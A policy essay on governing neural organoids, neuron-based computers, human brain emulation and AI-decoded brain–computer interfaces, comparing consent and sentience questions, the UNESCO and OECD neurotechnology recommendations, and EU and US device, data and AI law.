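Both lines of human stem cells in DishBrain came from the foreskins of newborn boys. Adults presumably consented on the boys' behalf, but are unlikely to have foreseen that the cells would be used to play Pong.

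In Britain, the Human Tissue Act 2004 requires consent for storing and using a donor's tissue in research, but excludes material that a laboratory creates outside the body, such as stem-cell lines and everything grown from them. Parliament passed the Act after scandals over hospitals that had kept organs without permission, and had no reason to consider neurons on a chip. The UK Stem Cell Bank reviews projects that use its embryonic stem cells, but not those that use reprogrammed adult cells.

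Other countries have similar gaps. Germany strictly limits embryonic stem cells but doesn't apply those limits to reprogrammed ones, and the United States barely regulates organoids made from reprogrammed cells at the federal level. China's ethical guidelines of April 2025 go further, calling for specialist review committees, fresh consent when research takes an unexpected turn, and monitoring for signs of consciousness. But they set no numerical limits, so a laboratory can't easily tell when it has gone too far.

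The International Society for Stem Cell Research publishes the most influential professional rules. It asks scientists to report work on organoids in a dish but doesn't require a review, however complex the organoids are. University committees may review a project anyway, but they consider proposals one at a time and see only what researchers submit. A start-up that rents neurons over the internet may have no committee.

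Donors usually give broad consent to future research. In a US study, some participants regarded an organoid as an extension of the person whose cells it came from, and others may have religious objections to a hybrid of human tissue and machine. Two alternatives are tiered consent, in which donors choose among types of use, and dynamic consent, in which researchers ask donors again when a new use comes up. Both cost more, and some donors don't want to hear from a laboratory again.

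Withdrawing consent is harder still, because a stem-cell line may already have spread to many laboratories. Adding a separate question about computing to the donation form would take little effort and would respect the objections of new donors, but it would not address the lines already in use.

### Could the tissue feel anything?

The Nuffield Council on Bioethics reports broad scientific agreement that current organoids are not sentient. The Asilomar Conference's *Toward Global Oversight of Human Neural Organoid and Assembloid Research* (2026) explains that organoids lack the connections between the thalamus and the cortex that many scientists consider essential for consciousness in mammals. It adds that, unless someone transplants them into an animal, organoids have no senses, muscles or body whose internal state they must regulate. A flat layer of neurons like DishBrain's is even simpler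 than an organoid.

There is no agreed test for whether an organoid can feel. The largest organoids contain one to two million neurons, about as many as a bee's brain, and scientists increasingly take seriously the possibility that bees feel. Small size alone therefore can't rule out feeling in organoids. The comparison is limited, though, because a bee's neurons form circuits for seeing, navigating and remembering flowers, which organoids lack.

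Jonathan Birch, the philosopher who objected to calling Eon's fly an "uploaded animal", has proposed a way to act without first settling whether something is sentient. He calls something a "sentience candidate" if the evidence makes sentience a realistic possibility that policymakers would be irresponsible to ignore. He argues that precautions should then be proportionate to the risk and shouldn't have to wait for proof. A review he led used similar reasoning to assess crabs and octopuses against eight criteria based on their nervous systems and behaviour, and it influenced Britain's decision to recognise them as sentient in law.

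Birch and Heather Browning have suggested bringing organoids under the law on animal experiments. In Britain, scientists would then need a licence and would have to weigh the harm against the benefit. Julian Koplin and Julian Savulescu have suggested rules based on an organoid's equivalent fetal age.

An animal-style licence would be a heavy burden for research on tissue that almost certainly feels nothing. Researchers also use some organoids in place of animals that certainly can suffer, and a licence could discourage this. Birch's approach is easier to defend as a trigger for later regulation. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics recommends something similar, a shared framework for identifying models that might become sentience candidates. Identifying one could then prompt a mandatory ethical review.

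That trigger matters more when organoids are used for computing. A plain organoid receives no input from the world and cannot act on it, which is one reason to think it feels nothing. A living neural computer can do both, and the Nuffield Council on Bioethics lists connection to a computer among the factors that could make sentience more likely. DishBrain's connection is very limited, with only eight sensory electrodes. But engineers who want more capable cultures will add channels, cells and longer memory, which would make the welfare question harder to dismiss. Training the tissue with a stimulus it tends to avoid would also become an ethical concern if the tissue could find that stimulus unpleasant.

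### Proposals for oversight

In November 2025, 17 scientists, ethicists and lawyers called in the journal Science for a continuing international process to monitor research on organoids and assembloids (several organoids joined together) and offer guidance (Pașca, Arlotta and colleagues, *The need for a global effort*, 2025). Days later, a larger group met at Asilomar in California, where biologists had debated the safety of genetic engineering in 1975. The Dana Foundation and Stanford's Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute paid for the meeting.

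The resulting report, published in September 2026, recommends a two- to three-year project to draft guidelines, build a monitoring system and design a lasting organisation. The participants disagreed on whether the organisation should be a new body or part of an existing one. Most preferred guidance to binding rules. Journals and funders could support the guidance by making compliance a condition of publication or a grant. That would work on universities, but a company that sells access to neurons may not need to publish or apply for grants.

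Britain has moved slightly faster, but on a smaller scale. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics concluded that legislation would be premature and recommended best-practice guidance and better records. In July, according to the British Neuroscience Association (BNA, 2026), participants at a meeting agreed to set up an alliance to write the guidance, with the Council as coordinator.

A threshold for ethical review is of little use if nobody can tell who is approaching it, and the records needed to tell are lacking. One of the Asilomar working groups admitted, "We don't know how much neural organoid research is being done."

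### Which AI duties fit a dish

AI oversight covers what a device might do to people, while bioethics concerns what people owe to the donor, and to the tissue if it can feel. The danger to the public and the chance of sentience are both very low today, but both should grow as cultures become more capable. The donor's claim doesn't depend on capability, because someone who objects to their cells becoming part of a computer has the same objection however well the computer performs.

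Safety testing and the welfare of the culture could eventually conflict. An AI auditor would want to give a capable culture thousands of confusing or hostile inputs to see how it fails. If the culture were a sentience candidate, an ethics committee might want to limit those tests.

Even if the European Commission's clause on biological systems means that a dish of neurons playing a game counts as an AI system, many of the usual duties would have no practical effect. Regulators can't apply a compute threshold to operations that cells perform. A plan for preventing catastrophes would serve no purpose for a culture that struggles to return a ball four times in a row. Duties to protect a model's weights from theft don't fit either, because nobody can read the strengths of a culture's synapses and reproduce them in another culture. A laboratory can grow more neurons from the same stem cells, but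 it has to train them from scratch.

A culture of living neurons can't be copied exactly, which removes one danger of ordinary AI but makes testing less useful. A software company can test one copy of a model and sell a million identical ones, but a safety test on one culture is weak evidence of how the next will behave, or how the same culture will behave after a few months of growth and cell death. Anyone who relied on such a device would have to test every unit and keep retesting it.

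A requirement that a human be able to stop the system is easy to meet, because an operator can disconnect the electrodes at once. But an operator can't pause the cells, which die without life support and keep changing with it, so an investigator couldn't preserve a culture after an accident and examine it later in the same state. An electron microscope could reveal the culture's wiring, but only after the cells were dead.

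Keeping records makes more sense, because every pulse into the dish and every action out of it passes through an ordinary computer, which can log them all. An inspector can also read the decoder's code and weights. If a living neural computer did something dangerous in the near future, the conventional software would be the first place to look.

The most useful duty to place on developers at present would be to publish a comparison like the one Cole made possible, with the neurons' signals replaced by random noise. If performance stays the same, the customer is paying for neurons that don't improve it, and a regulator can treat the product as ordinary software. If performance drops, the size of the drop is evidence of how much the neurons contribute.

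Rules based on use should apply to computers made of living neurons as they would to any other machine. A company that put a neuron culture in control of a wheelchair should have to show that the wheelchair was accurate and reliable, which would be impossible with today's cultures.

Rental companies could also ask customers what they want the neurons for. The answers would help a company respect limits that donors had set, and would begin a record of what people are doing with these cells. Asking would do little against misuse of AI, because the cultures are too weak to help a criminal. The Asilomar report warns that organoids could help someone develop weapons that attack the nervous system, but that would mean exposing tissue to toxins or germs, and a remote customer who mainly sends electrical pulses has little opportunity to do so. The few companies that rent out neurons are easy to find,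 but laboratories that grow their own are harder to count, since any specialist laboratory can buy a kit for reprogramming skin cells.

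## The UNESCO Recommendation on neurotechnology

In November 2025, UNESCO's member states met in Samarkand, Uzbekistan, and adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology, which gives governments common guidance on devices that read or alter a living person's brain. It deals in detail with people who use neurotechnology and people whose employers or schools might want them to use it. It is much less clear how the Recommendation applies to machines that copy a brain.

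### Drafting and legal force

UNESCO's General Conference, in which every member state has a vote, ordered the Recommendation in November 2023. The experts under Chneiweiss and Farahany wrote a first draft in 2024, and all 194 member states then negotiated the wording, according to a brochure by UNESCO's national commissions in Germany, Britain and Canada. Smedley (2025) counts six years of work, much of it tied to UNESCO's guidance on AI.

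The Recommendation "entered into force" on 12 November 2025, but it is non-binding guidance that states can use as a basis for national policies, according to UN News' *Mind over machine* (2025). No regulator can fine a company for ignoring it. UNESCO's constitution requires members to submit each new recommendation to their competent authorities within a year of the session's end, in this case by November 2026, but a government can do so without changing any law or policy.

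The text could still acquire legal weight. Inside Privacy suggests that legislators may use it as a starting point and that it could serve as persuasive authority in enforcing existing privacy law. The law firm cites the precedent of UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation on AI, which it credits with partly inspiring the EU AI Act. The timing weakens this example. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, seven months before UNESCO adopted its text, so any influence must have come through UNESCO's drafts or during the later negotiations.

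### What states should do

Health Tech World's *Unesco adopts global standards on neurotech 'wild west'* (2025) counts more than 100 recommendations in the UNESCO text. Some encourage neurotechnology, such as those saying that states should fund research for the public good (paragraph 71) and offer grants or tax incentives for medical devices (paragraph 79).

The provisions on work are among the most specific. Under paragraph 124, employers should consult workers and decide jointly with them before introducing neurotechnology. Each worker's participation should then be opt-in, with the freedom to opt out later. A haulage company that wanted its drivers to wear fatigue-monitoring headbands would therefore need the agreement of both the workforce and each driver. It should also not collect data outside working hours.

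Under the UNESCO Recommendation, schools should not use neurotechnology to improve the performance of healthy children, though they may use it to help pupils with learning difficulties. For consumer products, the Recommendation calls for an easy way to switch off neural sensors in earbuds or glasses, and a ban on marketing to people while they sleep.

The general rule for data is that a company needs either a legal basis or the person's explicit opt-in, except in life-threatening medical emergencies. Horiuchi (2026) adds in *Governing Mental-State Inference* that paragraphs 85 and 86 address companies that require people to hand over such data to use a product. Paragraph 83 recommends "risk-based" and tiered regulation, similar to that in AI law, but leaves states to define the tiers.

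### A chip, a scan, an emulation and a mouse

UNESCO's *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology* (2024) defined neurotechnology as hardware and software that "directly access, monitor, analyze, predict or modulate the nervous system", and it dealt only with humans. Governments later changed some of the draft's wording, but the commissions' brochure describes the adopted definition similarly, as covering devices, systems and procedures that interact with the human nervous system.

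A neuromorphic chip doesn't meet this definition by itself. A brain implant that contains the chip is neurotechnology, but it would also be neurotechnology with an ordinary processor.

The Recommendation can also apply to a chip because of the data the chip processes. It covers data from outside the nervous system if someone can use them to infer mental states, and the 2024 draft gave voice analysis, typing dynamics and facial emotion recognition as examples. Footage from a camera that learns its owner's gestures would not be covered if the camera only recognised commands, but it would be if the software also used it to infer whether the owner was angry.

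The scan of a human brain can reasonably be classed as neural data under the Recommendation, because a scan that shows every synapse records a nervous system's structure in about as much detail as anyone could. Its owner probably couldn't avoid that classification by arguing that nobody can yet read a thought from a wiring diagram. Paragraph 85 does concern data "enabling mental-state inferences", but the brochure attaches that condition only to indirect and non-neural data.

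A more serious difficulty is that the donor of a whole brain will be dead. The Recommendation mainly covers living people who can agree, refuse and change their minds, and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation doesn't apply to the dead. A European state that implemented the Recommendation only through that regulation would protect a scan of tissue from a living surgical patient, but not a scan of a dead donor's whole brain.

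The running emulation falls outside the definition of neurotechnology because it has no human nervous system to measure or alter. The firing of its simulated neurons is information about a program. But the 2024 draft covered the "use and reuse" of data collected from a nervous system, so building the emulation from a scan would count as a use of neural data and would require the donor's consent. The Recommendation does not protect the emulation once it is running, and it sets no test of what the emulation might do to other people.

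The principles on mental privacy might apply in one exceptional case, if somebody questioned the emulation to find out what the donor had remembered or believed. Its answers would be non-neural data from which the questioner could infer a person's mental states. The principles would protect the donor's privacy, though, not the emulation's.

Horizon Magazine's *The AI revolution reaching inside the brain* reports that Jirsa hopes surgeons will be able to test an operation on a medical "digital twin", a virtual copy of a patient's brain. This software arguably counts as neurotechnology under the draft's definition because it predicts what a living nervous system will do. The definition would not cover an emulation of a dead donor's brain, even a far more detailed one, because it does not model a living person.

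The mouse connectome is also outside the Recommendation's scope, because the mouse isn't human. The draft only acknowledged that animal research raises its own considerations, and rules on animal experiments have little to do with how people later use the map. Yet the mouse connectome may interest AI developers most, even though it is furthest from UNESCO's concerns, because a laboratory looking for the cortex's learning rule would probably start with a mouse.

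On this reading, the Recommendation covers a program that guesses a customer's mood from typing speed but not a running copy of a human brain. That scope makes sense for an agreement about mental privacy, but it would be a poor basis for deciding which brain-related technologies are dangerous.

### One word in the OECD's definition

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, had agreed on guidance six years earlier. Its *Recommendation of the Council on Responsible Innovation in Neurotechnology* (2019) defines neurotechnology more broadly, as devices and procedures that access, monitor, investigate, assess, manipulate "and/or emulate" people's neural systems.

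The Recommendation covers the human emulation because it includes the word "emulate". It doesn't cover the mouse, which isn't a natural person. The scan counts as "personal brain data" if it belongs to an identified or identifiable individual, so that part of the guidance wouldn't apply to a laboratory that could make the scan truly anonymous. Whether the chip is covered depends on what "the neural systems of natural persons" means. A neuromorphic machine built to simulate human cortex might qualify if the phrase means human brains in general, but not if it means the brains of particular people. A chip with generic artificial neurons, such as Loihi 2, is unlikely to qualify on either reading.

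The wider definition changes little in practice. The stated purpose is responsible innovation "for health", and the text defines safety as an acceptable level of probable benefits and risks to health. An emulation doing office work would count as neurotechnology, but the safety principle would barely apply to it. The current summary of neurotechnology in the OECD's *Responsible innovation* also leaves out emulation, which suggests that the word was never central.

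Under one of the OECD's privacy principles, people should have options for "accessing, amending and deleting" their data. With a headband, deletion removes recordings from a server. If the principle were applied to an emulation, deleting every copy of the donor's data would also delete the emulation, because its connection strengths come from the scan. If the emulation had interests of its own, a right meant to protect the donor could end another person's existence.

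### Neuroethics and AI rules side by side

UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation on AI might cover what its neurotechnology text leaves out. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) describes the 2021 Recommendation as a global framework of ten principles based on human rights, and reports that several countries have adopted them. The Recommendation treats AI systems as systems that process information in a way that resembles intelligent behaviour. That description doesn't depend on the hardware, so it could apply to a neuromorphic computer, a culture of neurons playing a game or a human emulation.

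Under the 2021 Recommendation, however, an emulation would count as a product. Its position is that responsibility must always rest with people or organisations, and that states should not give AI systems legal personality. This is sensible for a chatbot, since it stops a company from blaming its software. But if a government applied it to an emulated human, the emulation could not own property or enforce a contract, whatever anyone later discovered about its mind.

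The table compares these three texts with binding AI law.

| | UNESCO on neurotechnology (2025) | OECD on neurotechnology (2019) | UNESCO on AI (2021) | EU AI Act and California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is protected | Dignity, mental privacy, freedom of thought | Health, autonomy, personal brain data | Human rights, society, the environment | Health, safety and rights (EU); the public, against catastrophes (California) |
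| What triggers a duty | Measuring or altering a human nervous system, or handling data that reveal mental states | Developing or using neurotechnology, mainly for health | Developing or using an AI system | Certain uses and model capabilities (EU); training compute (California) |
| Who bears it | Mainly states, which should then regulate companies and employers | Governments, companies and researchers | Mainly states | Mostly companies that develop or use AI |
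| Legal force | Non-binding | Non-binding | Non-binding | Binding, with penalties |
| Research | Included, with ethical standards from the start | Included | Included | Largely exempt (EU); covered only above the compute threshold (California) |
| Large-scale or loss-of-control risk | Surveillance and social control, but not loss of control over a system | Misuse and manipulation, but not loss of control over a system | Human oversight, but no test for dangerous capabilities | Included for the most capable models |

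As the row on research shows, the non-binding texts apply while a scientist is still planning an experiment, a stage the EU Act mostly doesn't cover. The row on large-scale risk shows that AI law deals with models that could harm thousands of people who never used them, a danger the neurotechnology texts hardly consider.

### What AI oversight could borrow

Neuroethics can give AI oversight a way to review projects before they begin. If a university wanted to scan a donated human brain and emulate it, the EU AI Act's research exemption would probably apply until someone used the emulation for something other than research. An ethics committee could examine the project before the donor signed anything. It could ask what the donor understood, who would be allowed to run the emulation, and what the team would do if the emulation seemed distressed.

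Medical research also has a tradition of caring for participants after a study ends. *Ethical Guidance for Investigational Implantable Neural Device Studies* draws on research into psychological harm, post-trial arrangements, and decisions about removing implants. Its recommendations take account of EU medical-device law and the UNESCO Recommendation. A participant may rely on an implant that the manufacturer no longer wants to support. Users can come to depend on a chatbot too, but AI safety law has no well-developed equivalent of aftercare for when a developer withdraws one.

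UNESCO's requirement of a joint decision with the workforce is also useful, because it addresses the pressure on workers who don't feel free to refuse. A capability test could show that a monitoring system was accurate and secure without showing whether workers felt free to refuse it.

The breadth of UNESCO's data rules is another strength. Horiuchi imagines an employer who receives a score that labels an applicant emotionally unstable. The score could come from neural signals recorded by a wearable device or from the applicant's writing and online posts, but the employer uses it the same way, with the same consequence for the applicant. A statute limited to neural data might cover only the first case, but UNESCO's ethical principles apply to both.

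The score can harm the applicant even if it is nearly useless. In a study Horiuchi cites, two of OpenAI's older language models estimated people's personality traits from archived Facebook posts. The estimates had an average correlation of 0.29 with people's own questionnaire answers, so they accounted for only about 8% of the variation between people. The applicant needs protection because the employer might believe the score, even though the software hasn't read anyone's mind. Horiuchi objects to calling such outputs "mental data" because the term makes a guess sound like a fact.

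However, consent can't protect people who were never asked. A thousand volunteers might freely agree to let a company train a model on their brain recordings. If a criminal later used the model to attack a hospital's computers, the patients would have had no say in it. So even if every volunteer consented, someone would still have to test what the model could do.

### Soft, broad and silent on capability

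UNESCO's Recommendation is non-binding, but Horiuchi identifies a more practical weakness. The text doesn't specify an operational trigger, assign duties to particular organisations, or provide a remedy. For now, this leaves a regulator with little to enforce, and a customer whose headband data turned up in an advertising database would have to rely on national law. A determined government could fill in the missing details, and states with different legal systems might never have agreed on them.

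Kristen Mathews, a lawyer quoted in Health Tech World, thinks "neural data" may be too broad a category. She would prefer rules against specific practices, such as using the data for behavioural advertising. A wiring diagram from preserved tissue and a concentration score from a headband are both neural data, but a thief could exploit them in very different ways. The OECD reached a related conclusion in October 2026 after studying 16 neurotechnology companies. LaCasse's *New OECD report examines neural data governance issues* quotes OECD analyst Christina Michelakaki as saying that a "one-size-fits-all approach isn't likely to be effective".

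I find this criticism only partly convincing. A narrow ban on advertising would be easier to enforce, but it would not cover Horiuchi's employer. It would probably be better to let the broad category determine what the rules cover and make the duties depend on how somebody uses the data. UNESCO recommends tiers for this purpose but does not define them.

The lack of rules on capability is more important for AI safety. *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models* reports that companies are starting to market "brain data as a service", and predicts that the incentive to sell such data will grow if they become a standard input for improving general AI systems. UNESCO's rules would require a proper basis for sharing the recordings, but they set no threshold for the capability of the resulting model. A clinic that improves an epilepsy detector would face the same questions about consent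 as a company that improves a leading language model, though only the company's work might endanger the wider public.

The European Commission's independent ethics advisers also want oversight to extend beyond data. In *Governing neuro-AI*, a statement of 8 September 2026 from the Ethics Advice Mechanism, they argue that governments should oversee whole "neuro-AI infrastructures", including devices, models, cloud services and business practices. They worry that an adaptive system could infer a person's mental state, respond to it and gradually shape how that person thinks. They acknowledge that many of these abilities are still unevenly developed.

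This approach would catch harms that can't be seen in any single recording. A company could have valid consent for each sensor and still build a system that manipulates its users. But the advisers define the infrastructure by its use for AI-powered neurotechnology, so they too are mainly concerned with people connected to a machine. AI law would still have to cover a neuromorphic data centre with no users connected to it, or a learning rule taken from a mouse brain.

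### Follow-up in 2026

So far, the Recommendation has led more visibly to explanation and consultation than to new legislation. In March 2026, the UK National Commission for UNESCO (2026) announced a brochure it had written with its German and Canadian counterparts. The brochure turns selected paragraphs of the Recommendation into policies that governments could adopt for medicine, consumer products, workplaces and children. It is useful to officials drafting rules, but it doesn't commit any of the three governments to draft them.

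Britain's data protection regulator is preparing guidance on the privacy of neural data and aims to open it to public consultation in early 2027. Robert McCombe, who advises the regulator on emerging technology, told LaCasse that this was a rare opportunity to provide certainty before the latest consumer devices became widespread. The guidance would clarify how existing law applies to companies. LaCasse doesn't present it as a response to UNESCO, so it is only indirect evidence that the Recommendation is having an effect.

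UN Secretary-General António Guterres recommended in a report dated 27 August that states prohibit the coercive use of neurotechnology in their justice systems and treat neural data as highly sensitive. His recommendations also don't bind governments and have no timetable, according to Inside BCI's *UN Secretary-General recommends banning coercive use of neurotechnology in justice systems* (2026). The General Assembly requested the report in December 2024, before UNESCO's text existed, so the report is separate from work to carry out the Recommendation.

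UNESCO has promised states a method for assessing their readiness, frameworks for ethical impact assessment, and training. States that want to enforce the data provisions will also need regulators who know the industry. The 16 companies in the OECD's study reported dealing with medical-device regulators, but almost none reported any contact with a data protection authority.

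## Brain–computer interfaces with AI decoders

A brain–computer interface turns brain signals into commands, or sends signals into the brain. Many now use AI to interpret the signals, so the regulators of medical devices, personal data and AI can all have authority over the same product. In Europe, an implant may have to satisfy two overlapping safety laws, while a headband with similar software can avoid most of the requirements of both.

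### From electrodes to sentences

In 2023, surgeons placed four grids of 64 electrodes each in the brain of Casey Harrell, a 45-year-old man with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. The grids sit in the area that controls the speech muscles. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) reports that he used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours, communicating at an average of 56 words a minute. Before the implant, people who had learned to understand his speech could relay about 7 words a minute.

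When Harrell tries to speak, the electrodes pick up spikes from nearby neurons. Every 20 milliseconds, software counts the spikes at each electrode and measures the signal's strength, which gives 512 numbers. Every 80 milliseconds, a neural network called the decoder uses these numbers to estimate how likely it is that he is trying to make each of the 39 sounds of American English. A language model then looks for the most probable words in a vocabulary of 125,000, and a larger one ranks the candidate sentences when he finishes.

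The language model can overrule the decoder. Suppose Harrell tries to say "I ate a pear", and the decoder gives "bear" a probability of 0.6 and "pear" 0.4. If the language model gives "pear" a probability of 0.02 after "I ate a", and "bear" only 0.001, the combined scores are

bear: 0.6 × 0.001 = 0.0006

pear: 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.008.

The system correctly displays "pear". But if he had been joking about eating a bear, it would probably still have displayed "pear", and a listener would have had no reason to suspect a mistake.

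In tests where Harrell repeated sentences from a screen, the system got 99.2% of the words right. Conversation was harder. Of about 183,000 sentences, he rated 53% as exactly right, corrected 13% and rated 26% as mostly correct. Nearly 8%, or about 14,000 sentences, were wrong. He rated strictly, and a missing plural was enough to lose the top rating. Even so, a regulator who saw only the 99.2% figure would expect too much of the device in daily life.

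Harrell's decoder responds to attempts to speak. Researchers at Stanford have decoded sentences that people only imagined saying, with 74% accuracy, according to The Scientist's *Brain-Computer Interface Lets Users Communicate Using Thoughts*. The participants were imagining sentences on cue, which is far from having a private train of thought read. But because imagined speech can be decoded, a future implant will need a reliable way to tell what its user wants to say aloud. The Stanford team tested one such method, in which the user imagines a password to switch the decoding on.

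### The implant in Europe

A company that wanted to sell Harrell's system in the EU would first need approval under the Medical Devices Regulation. The regulation puts powered implants in its highest risk class, so an independent assessor, called a notified body, would examine the design and the clinical evidence.

Because device law requires that outside assessment, the AI Act would also classify the decoder as high-risk. The law firm Taylor Wessing explains that only a narrow group of medical devices, which manufacturers may certify themselves, can avoid this classification. From August 2028, the decoder would also have to meet the AI Act's requirements on training data, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy.

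Both laws require the company to manage risks, run a quality system, write technical documentation and monitor the product after sale, so it can combine the paperwork. This year's amendment to the AI Act lets assessors apply once for designation under both laws. It also lets existing device assessors check AI systems, under certain conditions, for 18 months from 27 July 2026. That period ends in January 2028, about six months before the AI duties for medical devices begin, so an assessor that delays its application could leave its customers waiting.

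The amendment offers some relief from duplicated duties. According to the Official Journal of the European Union, the Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 which AI Act duties can be limited because product law already gives equal or better protection. Until then, a company developing an implant can't be sure which work it will have to do twice.

Even a trial could fall under both laws. The AI Act's exemption for research doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions, and Harrell used his system at home, partly to keep a full-time job. The amended Act allows such tests of AI in medical devices, subject to safeguards, but the separate rules on medical trials still apply.

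### The headband in Europe

A headband that picks up brain waves and shows its wearer a concentration score is a medical device if the manufacturer claims that it treats attention disorders. If the manufacturer promises only better focus, it usually isn't, even if the sensors and software are identical. EU device law does cover headbands that send current into the brain without a medical purpose, so this gap concerns products that only read brain activity.

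The AI Act can also cover the headband through its list of high-risk uses, which includes emotion recognition. An app that reports anger would probably be high-risk from December 2027. Under the Act, physical states such as fatigue aren't emotions. The Act doesn't mention concentration, so the manufacturer of a focus headband could reasonably argue that the high-risk duties don't apply.

The same distinction matters at work, where the Act already bans AI that infers emotions from data about people's bodies, except for medical or safety reasons. A haulage company may use a headband to detect whether drivers are tired, but not whether they are unhappy.

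The Act's ban on manipulation applies to both products and has been in force since February 2025. It covers AI that uses subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in a way that causes significant harm, or is likely to. Recital 29 notes that "machine-brain interfaces" could make such manipulation easier, because they give more control over what a person sees or feels. The recital doesn't ban the interfaces, and it protects lawful medical treatment.

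Suppose the headband's app waits until the wearer's concentration drops and then shows an advertisement for online gambling. If wearers lose money they can't afford to lose, a regulator would have a good case under the ban. Using the same technique to advertise a soft drink would probably cause too little harm for the ban to apply. The ban therefore covers the worst abuses of brain data and leaves most targeted advertising to data protection law.

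That law, the General Data Protection Regulation, doesn't mention neural data. It gives special protection to health data, which would include the recordings from Harrell's implant. A concentration score gets that protection only if it reveals something about the wearer's health, which is debatable. The amended AI Act doesn't change these rules, so a company has to comply with both laws.

The aims of the two laws can conflict. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to keep automatic logs so that investigators can find out what went wrong. Harrell's system has a privacy mode that he could use to stop recording any conversation he didn't want researchers to keep. A manufacturer could satisfy both laws by logging when the decoder changed or failed without logging the words, but investigators would then find it harder to work out why the decoder had chosen a wrong word.

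### Two products in the United States

In the US, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is the main regulator of implants. Harrell's trial, which is still running, has an FDA exemption that lets doctors test an unapproved device. At first, a researcher had to be present whenever he used the system. After 281 days, a change to the exemption allowed his carers to set it up without a researcher, and on days when he used the system, his average use rose from 3.7 to 9.5 hours. A company that wanted to sell the system would need the FDA's approval, but no federal AI law would require a second assessment.

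The focus headband gets much less regulatory attention. The FDA generally doesn't enforce its device rules against low-risk products that people buy for relaxation, sleep or concentration. The federal law on medical privacy covers hospitals, insurers and their contractors, but not a company that sells headbands directly to the public. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act if the company deceives its customers or treats them unfairly. Davis Wright Tremaine's *U.S. Senators Propose "MIND Act" to Study and Recommend National Standards* (2025) notes that the United States has no comprehensive federal privacy law and no federal law on neural data.

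The law firm Alston & Bird lists four states that regulate neural data: California, Colorado, Connecticut and Montana. Their definitions differ. California covers measurements of the central nervous system (the brain and spinal cord) and of the peripheral nerves in the rest of the body. Connecticut, whose rule took effect in July 2026, covers only the central nervous system. Colorado covers both, but only if someone uses or intends to use the data to identify a person. Montana put its rule into a genetic privacy law.

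| Do these count as neural data? | California | Colorado | Connecticut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain waves behind a concentration score | Yes | No | Yes |
| Brain waves used to log in to a phone | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nerve signals from a wristband that controls a game | Yes | No | No |
| Mood guessed from typing speed | No | No | No |

California has the broadest definition but imposes a weaker duty than Colorado or Connecticut. It gives people a right to limit what a company does with sensitive data, while the other two states require consent before a company uses the data. The company that sells the headband could simply ask every customer for consent, which would probably satisfy all three states on that point. A company that prefers to do the minimum needs a separate legal analysis for each state.

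These statutes give Harrell little extra protection. California's privacy law regulates businesses, but a public university runs his part of the trial. The law would matter more if a company took over the technology and used customers' recordings to improve other products.

### The MIND Act

On 29 September 2025, three Democratic senators, Chuck Schumer, Maria Cantwell and Ed Markey, proposed a federal bill on neural data called the Management of Individuals' Neural Data Act (MIND Act). The bill would mainly direct the FTC to study how existing law treats neural data and to recommend what Congress should add. Inside Privacy reports that it would also require White House science officials to issue guidance on federal agencies' use of neurotechnology.

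The bill covers implants as well as headbands, earbuds and wristbands, as Cooley's *The MIND Act* (2025) explains, and its definition of neural data includes data from the peripheral nerves. It also asks the FTC to look at related data that can reveal a person's mental state, so the study could cover moods guessed from typing, which all three definitions in the table leave out. U.S. Congress' *S. 2925* (2025) expresses concern about companies that combine neurotechnology with AI and digital platforms, which a study of headbands alone might miss.

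The bill has made little progress. PolicySoup's *MIND Act of 2025* lists it as still in committee, with only Democratic supporters. If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Even if it did pass, the FTC would have a year to report, and the report wouldn't bind any company.

### A decoder that keeps adapting

The signals from Harrell's brain shift slowly from day to day, which would make a fixed decoder less accurate, so his system keeps training while he uses it. The software adds each new sentence to the training data with 67% probability and otherwise keeps it for testing. It adopts an update only if the new version does better on the test sentences.

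A regulator can approve a procedure like this in advance. Since the end of 2022, US law has allowed the FDA to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with a device. The manufacturer describes the changes it expects, how it will test them and what could go wrong, and then doesn't need a new review for each change. Similarly, under the EU's AI Act, a change that the provider planned for in the original assessment doesn't count as a substantial modification. But the plan would also have to satisfy the assessor under European medical-device law.

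Advance approval has limits. On day 600, Card and colleagues replaced the whole decoder with a transformer. They saw no temporary drop in performance but didn't run a formal repeated comparison. That is understandable in a trial with one participant they knew well. A company making the same switch for thousands of users should have to show that the new decoder works for them, because a new design can fail in ways the old tests weren't designed to detect.

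The AI Act's exemption for devices already on sale when the high-risk duties begin could discourage such upgrades. A new type of decoder would probably be a significant design change and end the exemption, so some manufacturers might keep an older, less capable decoder to avoid the Act's duties.

### Chile's constitution and a headset

In October 2021, Chile amended its constitution to require that the law especially protect brain activity and the information that comes from it. The first major test of the amendment concerned a consumer headset.

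Guido Girardi, a former senator who had promoted the amendment, bought an Insight headset from the US company Emotiv. The headset recorded his brain waves, and Emotiv stored them in its cloud. His free licence didn't let him export his own recordings, and he argued that the company didn't protect them properly. Emotiv replied that he had accepted its terms and that it anonymised the data before using them for research.

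Chile's Supreme Court ruled unanimously for Girardi in August 2023. It held that using data for research required specific consent, even if the data was anonymised. It ordered Emotiv to delete his data and told the country's health and customs authorities to examine whether the headset and its data handling complied with the law.

The ruling shows that a country can deal with a headset outside medical law without creating a new regulator, since the court relied on a general right and sent the product to existing agencies. But the ruling came only after a well-informed customer sued, and it dealt with one person's recordings. The court also didn't test whether the headset's readings were accurate, which matters to anyone whose employer or teacher relies on them.

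### Who should do which job

European lawmakers are still debating how to regulate the implant. During negotiations on this year's amendment to the AI Act, the European Parliament wanted to move medical devices out of the Act's direct scope, but the final deal moved only machinery. MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026) attributes the machinery exemption to German pressure and says the device industry still wants a single regulatory route through medical law.

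It may still get one, because in December 2025 the Commission proposed a revision of device law that would do the same for medical devices. Parliament's health committee adopted its position on this in early December 2026, and RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee largely kept the proposal. The full Parliament aims to vote in early 2027, according to the Council of the EU, and must then agree on a text with member states.

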